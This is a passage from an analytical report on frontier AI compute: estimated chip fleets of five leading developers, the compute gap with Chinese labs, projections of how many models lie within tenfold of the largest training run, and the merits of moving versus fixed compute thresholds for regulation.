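| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Times smaller than OpenAI |
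|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.8 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 2.8 |

All five developers are within a factor of 3.2 of the largest on these estimates. Even with DeepMind at the top of its interval and SpaceXAI at the bottom of its own, the ratio is 4.6. The count of five developers within a factor of ten is therefore much more secure for chips than for training runs, where a small change in one estimate could put Google and Meta outside that range.

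The count of five is a minimum. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) began with the largest American developers because it knows that part of the industry best, and it leaves out Chinese developers for now. Any omitted developer with more than about 174,000 H100-equivalents would also be within a factor of ten of OpenAI. Epoch AI also knows little about how much computing power Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models.

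The quality of the estimates varies too. OpenAI disclosed that its total power capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to a chip count using Nvidia's sales, as its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million, close to the main estimate. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a rival, so the memo is not a neutral source. The figure is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how many of the company's chips go to its AI lab. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses about a third to two-thirds of Google's chips.

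The number of chips a developer has limits the size of its training runs. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit format, a 1.3e27 FLOP run takes about 211,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. That is 12% of OpenAI's fleet and 34% of SpaceXAI's, so all five developers had enough chips for such a run at the end of 2025.

A developer's computing capacity doesn't show whether it has done a training run close in size to the largest. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research in 2025, and most research compute at AI developers goes to experiments. The same chips can also do one large run or many small ones. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. Together, those runs would use nearly 5e26 FLOP, about as much as training Grok 4, so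 the site could instead spend the month on one run of that size.

Chips also move between developers faster than developers gain or lose the ability to train. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which was about half of the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025. A well-funded sixth developer could also rent capacity instead of building it, because the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

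The growth of single sites may indicate how fast the largest training run will grow. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. If leading runs slowed to that rate, a record-sized model would stay within a factor of ten of the largest run for 23 months instead of 17. The count would tend to rise even if other developers caught up no faster. Longer runs, or runs spread over several sites, could maintain the earlier pace.

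### Chinese developers and the leaders

Before Grok-3, four of the 13 developers within a factor of ten of the largest training run were Chinese: Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Alibaba and 01.AI. None of the four met the higher cutoff that Grok-3 set, and no public estimate since then has placed any of them within a factor of ten again.

The gap in training compute between China and the rest of the world had been widening for some time. Epoch AI compared the ten largest models in China with the ten largest elsewhere, using data to January 2025. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. At its own growth rate, China needed about two years to reach the level the rest had already reached, which implies a gap of about 8.4-fold. On these trends, the gap would have passed tenfold by around May 2025, even without Grok-3. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that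 the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total compute had changed little.

That gap in total compute is large. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in the New York Times that Google alone was believed to have four times as many AI chips as all of China's companies. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that Horinger, one of China's largest data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Colossus 2 was therefore about 14 times as large, so Horinger would fall outside a tenfold cutoff for data centres.

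A developer can reach a tenth of the largest run's compute without the largest data centre. If the leading run is 1.3e27 FLOP, the tenfold cutoff is 1.3e26, which takes about 21,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days on the same assumptions as before. At $1.95 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI used as Anthropic's price in 2024, the run would cost roughly $90 million in 8-bit format, or twice that in 16-bit. MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than about $680 million on compute in 2025, so a run of this size would have been a large expense for either, though perhaps a possible one. It should be easier for a company as large as ByteDance or Alibaba.

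No Chinese developer appears in the 2026 count, but this is weak evidence that they couldn't train at a tenth of the record. They may have used their compute for other things, as MiniMax and Zhipu AI did when they put far more into experiments than into final runs, or they may have trained larger models without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their size. Matching the record would be harder because it takes ten times as many chips, which export controls make hard for Chinese companies to get.

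## Projecting the count and using it in rules

The two main projections of how many models will be near the largest training run appeared about five weeks apart in spring 2025, and neither projects the number of developers. Kumar and Manning start from all the compute the world will use for AI and divide it among models. Epoch AI starts from the size of the largest run and places the other models below it. Each result depends largely on one assumption about how concentrated compute will be.

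### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning's method has four steps:

1. Project the compute used for all AI work, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year.
2. Set aside part of it for training models that developers release: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving users, experiments and other uses.
3. Choose the largest model share, which is the leading run's share of that training compute. This fixes the size of the leading run.
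4. Divide the training compute among size bands below the leading run, then fill each band with models of random size until its compute runs out.

The growth rate in step 1 is a weighted average of two figures. The first is 6.3-fold a year, the growth in training compute in Epoch AI's database from 2017 to 2023. The second is 3.4-fold a year, from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. Kumar and Manning gave the second figure three times the weight of the first. But Dean's figure describes the leading AI company, combining 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's AI compute with 1.5-fold growth in that company's share. Kumar and Manning applied it to all AI work, for which 2.25 would have been a closer match.

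More recent measurements also suggest that 4.1 is too high. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives 2.6-fold for a single year. Overestimating growth inflates the number of models above a fixed size but makes almost no difference to the number near the leading run.

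For step 4, Kumar and Manning looked at how compute was divided among models in 2017–2023. Models that each used at most a fraction x of the compute of the year's largest model together accounted for roughly x^a of the year's total, with a between 0.9 and 1.1. If a is 1, models with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute account for 90% of the total, those with between a hundredth and a tenth account for 9%, and those with between a thousandth and a hundredth account for 0.9%.

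The largest model share is harder to estimate because it has varied widely from year to year. Kumar and Manning let it range from 5% to 50%, with a median of about 16%. In their 1,000 simulations, the median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date was 14 to 16 in each year from 2025 to 2028. The 90% intervals had lower bounds of 6 or 7 models and upper bounds of 25 to 35.

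Kumar and Manning also ran the model for 2020–2023 and compared its results with the real counts. For the tenfold band, the model's medians ranged from 9 to 12, while the real counts ranged from 7 to 19. Every real count fell within the model's 90% intervals, which they regard as considerable evidence that their forecast intervals will also contain the real counts.

The test gives the forecast only limited support. Kumar and Manning had fitted the model to data from the same years, and the intervals were so wide (5 to 35 for 2023) that the actual counts were likely to fall inside them. The test also didn't check the forecast's most important assumption, the distribution for the largest model share. It treated every value from 5% to 50% as equally likely, with a median of 27.5%, while the forecast favoured lower shares because Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest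 scale, as xAI, Inflection and Mistral had recently begun to do.

### Why the projection stays flat

A short calculation, which is not in Kumar and Manning's paper, gives nearly the same results as their 1,000 simulations. Call the year's total training compute T and the largest model share s, so that the leading run is sT. Models within a factor of ten of it receive 0.9T. If their sizes are spread evenly on a log scale, their average size is 0.39 of the leader's. The number of models is then:

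0.9T / (0.39 × sT) = 0.9 / (0.39 × s)

If s is 16%, this comes to about 14. Kumar and Manning chose a distribution for s with a 90% range of 6% to 41%, and those two shares give 38 and 6. Their model also redraws any share outside 5–50%, which narrows the 90% range to about 7–37% and gives 33 and 6, very close to the published interval.

The total, T, cancels out because faster growth in compute or a bigger allocation to training enlarges the leading run and all smaller runs in proportion. The count then depends only on s, which the model draws from the same distribution every year. The flat projection is therefore an assumption of the model, not evidence that the field will stay about as crowded as it is now. The model represents even the expected arrival of new developers as a one-time drop in the typical share, not as a trend.

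A flat median is also compatible with large swings from one year to the next, such as the near-tripling between 2020 and 2021.

Epoch AI made the number of models near the largest run an explicit input, with a different value in each of three scenarios:

| Scenario | Models over 10% of the largest run, 2030 | Where the number comes from | Cost of the largest training cluster, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
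| Conservative | 3 | The historical median, with one or two developers still investing at the top | $30 billion |
| Median | 11 | Growth of 11% a year since 2010 continues | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | 56 | A constant 18% of all notable models | $1 trillion |

The figure of 56 has the weakest basis of the three. Epoch AI chose 18% mainly to match a forecast its staff had made in July 2024, though 18% also fits the rapid rise of 2019–2024.

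The median scenario is closer to Kumar and Manning's than it looks. In it, all training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest, so the largest model share is about 20%. With that share, the formula above gives between 11 and 12 models, compared with Epoch AI's 11. Most of the gap between 11 and 15 comes from whether the largest model uses a fifth or a sixth of the compute.

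### What the largest model share implies about developers

The largest run's share of the year's training compute limits how many developers there could be, but only at the leader's own scale. If the run took half of the compute, at most two developers, including the leader, could have trained a model of that size. If it took 5%, the limit is 20, and at 16% it is six.

For developers within a factor of ten, the ceiling is too high to be useful. With the leader at 16%, the remaining 84% would be enough for 52 models a tenth as large. The share also gives no minimum, since one company could have trained all the models. When a database leaves out models, the leader's share looks larger than it was, and the ceiling comes out too low.

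Past ratios of models to developers give a rough way to convert a count of models into a count of developers. The mid-2025 list had six models from five developers inside the tenfold cutoff, and 33 models from 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP. At those ratios, 15 models would come from between 5 and 13 developers.

The low end of that range seems more likely, because compute has been concentrating. Dean expected the two or three largest AI companies to each hold 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already held 10–15% by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world as a whole. This concentration fits poorly with Kumar and Manning's expectation that the top will become more crowded, even though they took one of their growth figures from Dean.

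### The projections against 2025 and 2026

Kumar and Manning projected 14 new models in 2025 within a factor of ten of the largest run, with an interval of 7 to 25. Epoch AI's 11% trend implies six or seven. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes four models released that year with at least a tenth of Grok-3's compute, counting Grok-3 itself, and Grok 4 raised the count to five in July. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and a few others have no compute estimate and could bring the total into Kumar and Manning's interval, but the documented count is much closer to what Epoch AI's trend implies.

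Compute was also very concentrated in the first half of 2025. The models released in those months that have estimates on the list total about 7.7e26 FLOP. Grok-3 accounts for 60% of that, more than Kumar and Manning's maximum of 50%, though this share is exaggerated because the total omits models without estimates. Still, at 60% the formula predicts about four models near the top, which matches the list.

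The figures for 2026 are much worse, but one disclosure helps. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them far less, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). These included models that had advanced the state of the art. The totals include pretraining and the later stages of training, according to a forum post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

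If OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 9e26 FLOP, the tenfold cutoff is 9e25, and most of the year's Claude models were either below it or barely above it. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably used more, so Anthropic's place in the 2026 count now depends on those few models. The estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for Mythos also looks less reliable.

The disclosure also casts doubt on projections of the number of larger models. Kumar and Manning's median was 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's was about 30. If one of the most active leading developers rarely trains above that level, the real number is probably well below both.

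### A threshold that moves with the largest run

The same arithmetic can determine which models a law covers. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold. In their example, a regulator looks up the largest existing model every three months. Any model trained in the following three months has to meet extra reporting or transparency requirements if it is larger than that model or within a factor of ten of it. Developers know the cutoff in advance, because a new largest model doesn't change it until the next quarter.

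Suppose a regulator had applied this rule by release date in early 2025. The largest model on 1 January was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the cutoff would have been 5e24 FLOP until the end of March. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February at an estimated 3.4e25 FLOP, would have been covered. On 1 April the cutoff would have risen to 4.6e25 FLOP because of Grok-3, and an identical model released that month would have been exempt.

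Existing laws mostly use absolute thresholds. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI reported in May 2025. Models above it count as posing "systemic risk", and the EU's AI Office can raise or lower it. In the United States, the thresholds in force are in state law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework also used 10^26, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

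A fixed line takes in more models every year. Kumar and Manning's median for models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives an approximate number of new models a year:

| New models a year (from medians) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
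| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |

Hardware growth makes some increase of this kind hard to avoid. Lee expects that by the end of 2027 a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to do over 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, each above the EU's threshold.

The exact counts for absolute thresholds depend on inputs that cancel out of the tenfold count. When Kumar and Manning changed the weights on their two growth figures, the 2028 median for 10^25 ranged from 150 to 195. When they assumed that 70–90% of compute goes to training, it rose to 221. They also warn that these counts are not forecasts of how many models a law will cover. For instance, EU and US rules would not cover models available only in China, but they might cover a company that heavily modifies someone else's model.

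A steady caseload would make it easier for a regulator to plan its staffing, but this advantage is smaller than the flat medians suggest. To be fairly sure of coping, a regulator would have to prepare for around 30 models a year, even though it might get only seven.

### Objections to a moving threshold

The most basic objection to a moving threshold is that danger may depend on how much compute a model used, regardless of what other developers have trained since. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when a competitor trains one ten times as large. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the case for a moving threshold depends on whether risk comes from absolute compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. Position matters for some risks. The largest models are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before, and by the time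 a model is a tenth the size of the largest, people have usually had a year or more to study others like it. This supports using a moving threshold for the most demanding duties, such as outside testing before release, but it doesn't support dropping the fixed threshold, since a law could keep both.

One developer's much larger training run can also exempt its rivals from the extra requirements. Under the quarterly rule, the 11 or more developers that Grok-3 pushed out of the tenfold count could have released new models the same size as their old ones from April 2025 without meeting those requirements, even though the new models would have been no safer. A regulator could prevent this by limiting how fast the cutoff rises. With a limit of 1.5-fold a quarter, about the normal pace of growth, the cutoff would have taken six quarters to fully reflect Grok-3's ninefold jump. The regulator could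 also keep the requirements in force for models the rule already covered.

Secrecy makes a moving threshold harder to apply than a fixed one, because someone has to know the leader's compute as well as the developer's own. The exact figure is often proprietary (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025), and outside estimates are a poor substitute. For example, the commenter on backslashN's post first guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3e26 FLOP, but after the company's statement considered a figure about a quarter as large.

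A regulator could require developers to report their largest runs in confidence, but publishing a cutoff of exactly a tenth of the largest run would reveal the leader's figure. Rounding the cutoff would help. Some large runs might still go unreported, because no regulator can force disclosure from a developer outside its jurisdiction. If the regulator misses the largest run, the cutoff will be too low and the rule will cover more models than intended, which is an error on the cautious side.

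Efficiency gains are the hardest problem to fix. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms make training 1.8 to 5.3 times as efficient each year. At those rates, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold in 17 months to four years. Under a fixed threshold, the most capable exempt model improves each year as if it had 1.8 to 5.3 times as much compute. A moving threshold makes this worse because the cutoff itself rises about fivefold a year, which brings the combined effect to the equivalent of 9 to 26 times as much compute each year. A defender of the moving threshold can reply that exempt models stay about as far behind the leader as before, since the leader benefits from the same algorithms, but this holds only if the leader in compute is also among the leaders in efficiency.

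Anthropic's disclosure suggests this can't be taken for granted. Some of the most capable models of 2026 fell below the US states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and could have fallen below a tenfold cutoff too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, 机器之心 reports. McCandlish argued that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models, and said that such a threshold had left an incident involving the company Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. It expects this threshold to bring in more of its own models than of most competitors', which makes the proposal more credible.

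Measuring ability directly would avoid the problem, but no single measure is reliable yet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better loss than its o3 but a lower score on Anthropic's index of general ability, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Training compute at least includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

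A regulator that keeps using compute as its measure can compensate for efficiency gains by choosing a larger factor. With a leading run of 9e26 FLOP, a factor of 32 instead of ten would lower the cutoff from 9e25 to 2.8e25 FLOP and bring in some of the smaller, more efficient models. Based on Kumar and Manning's medians, this would raise the number of new models covered each year from about 15 to between 20 and 24.
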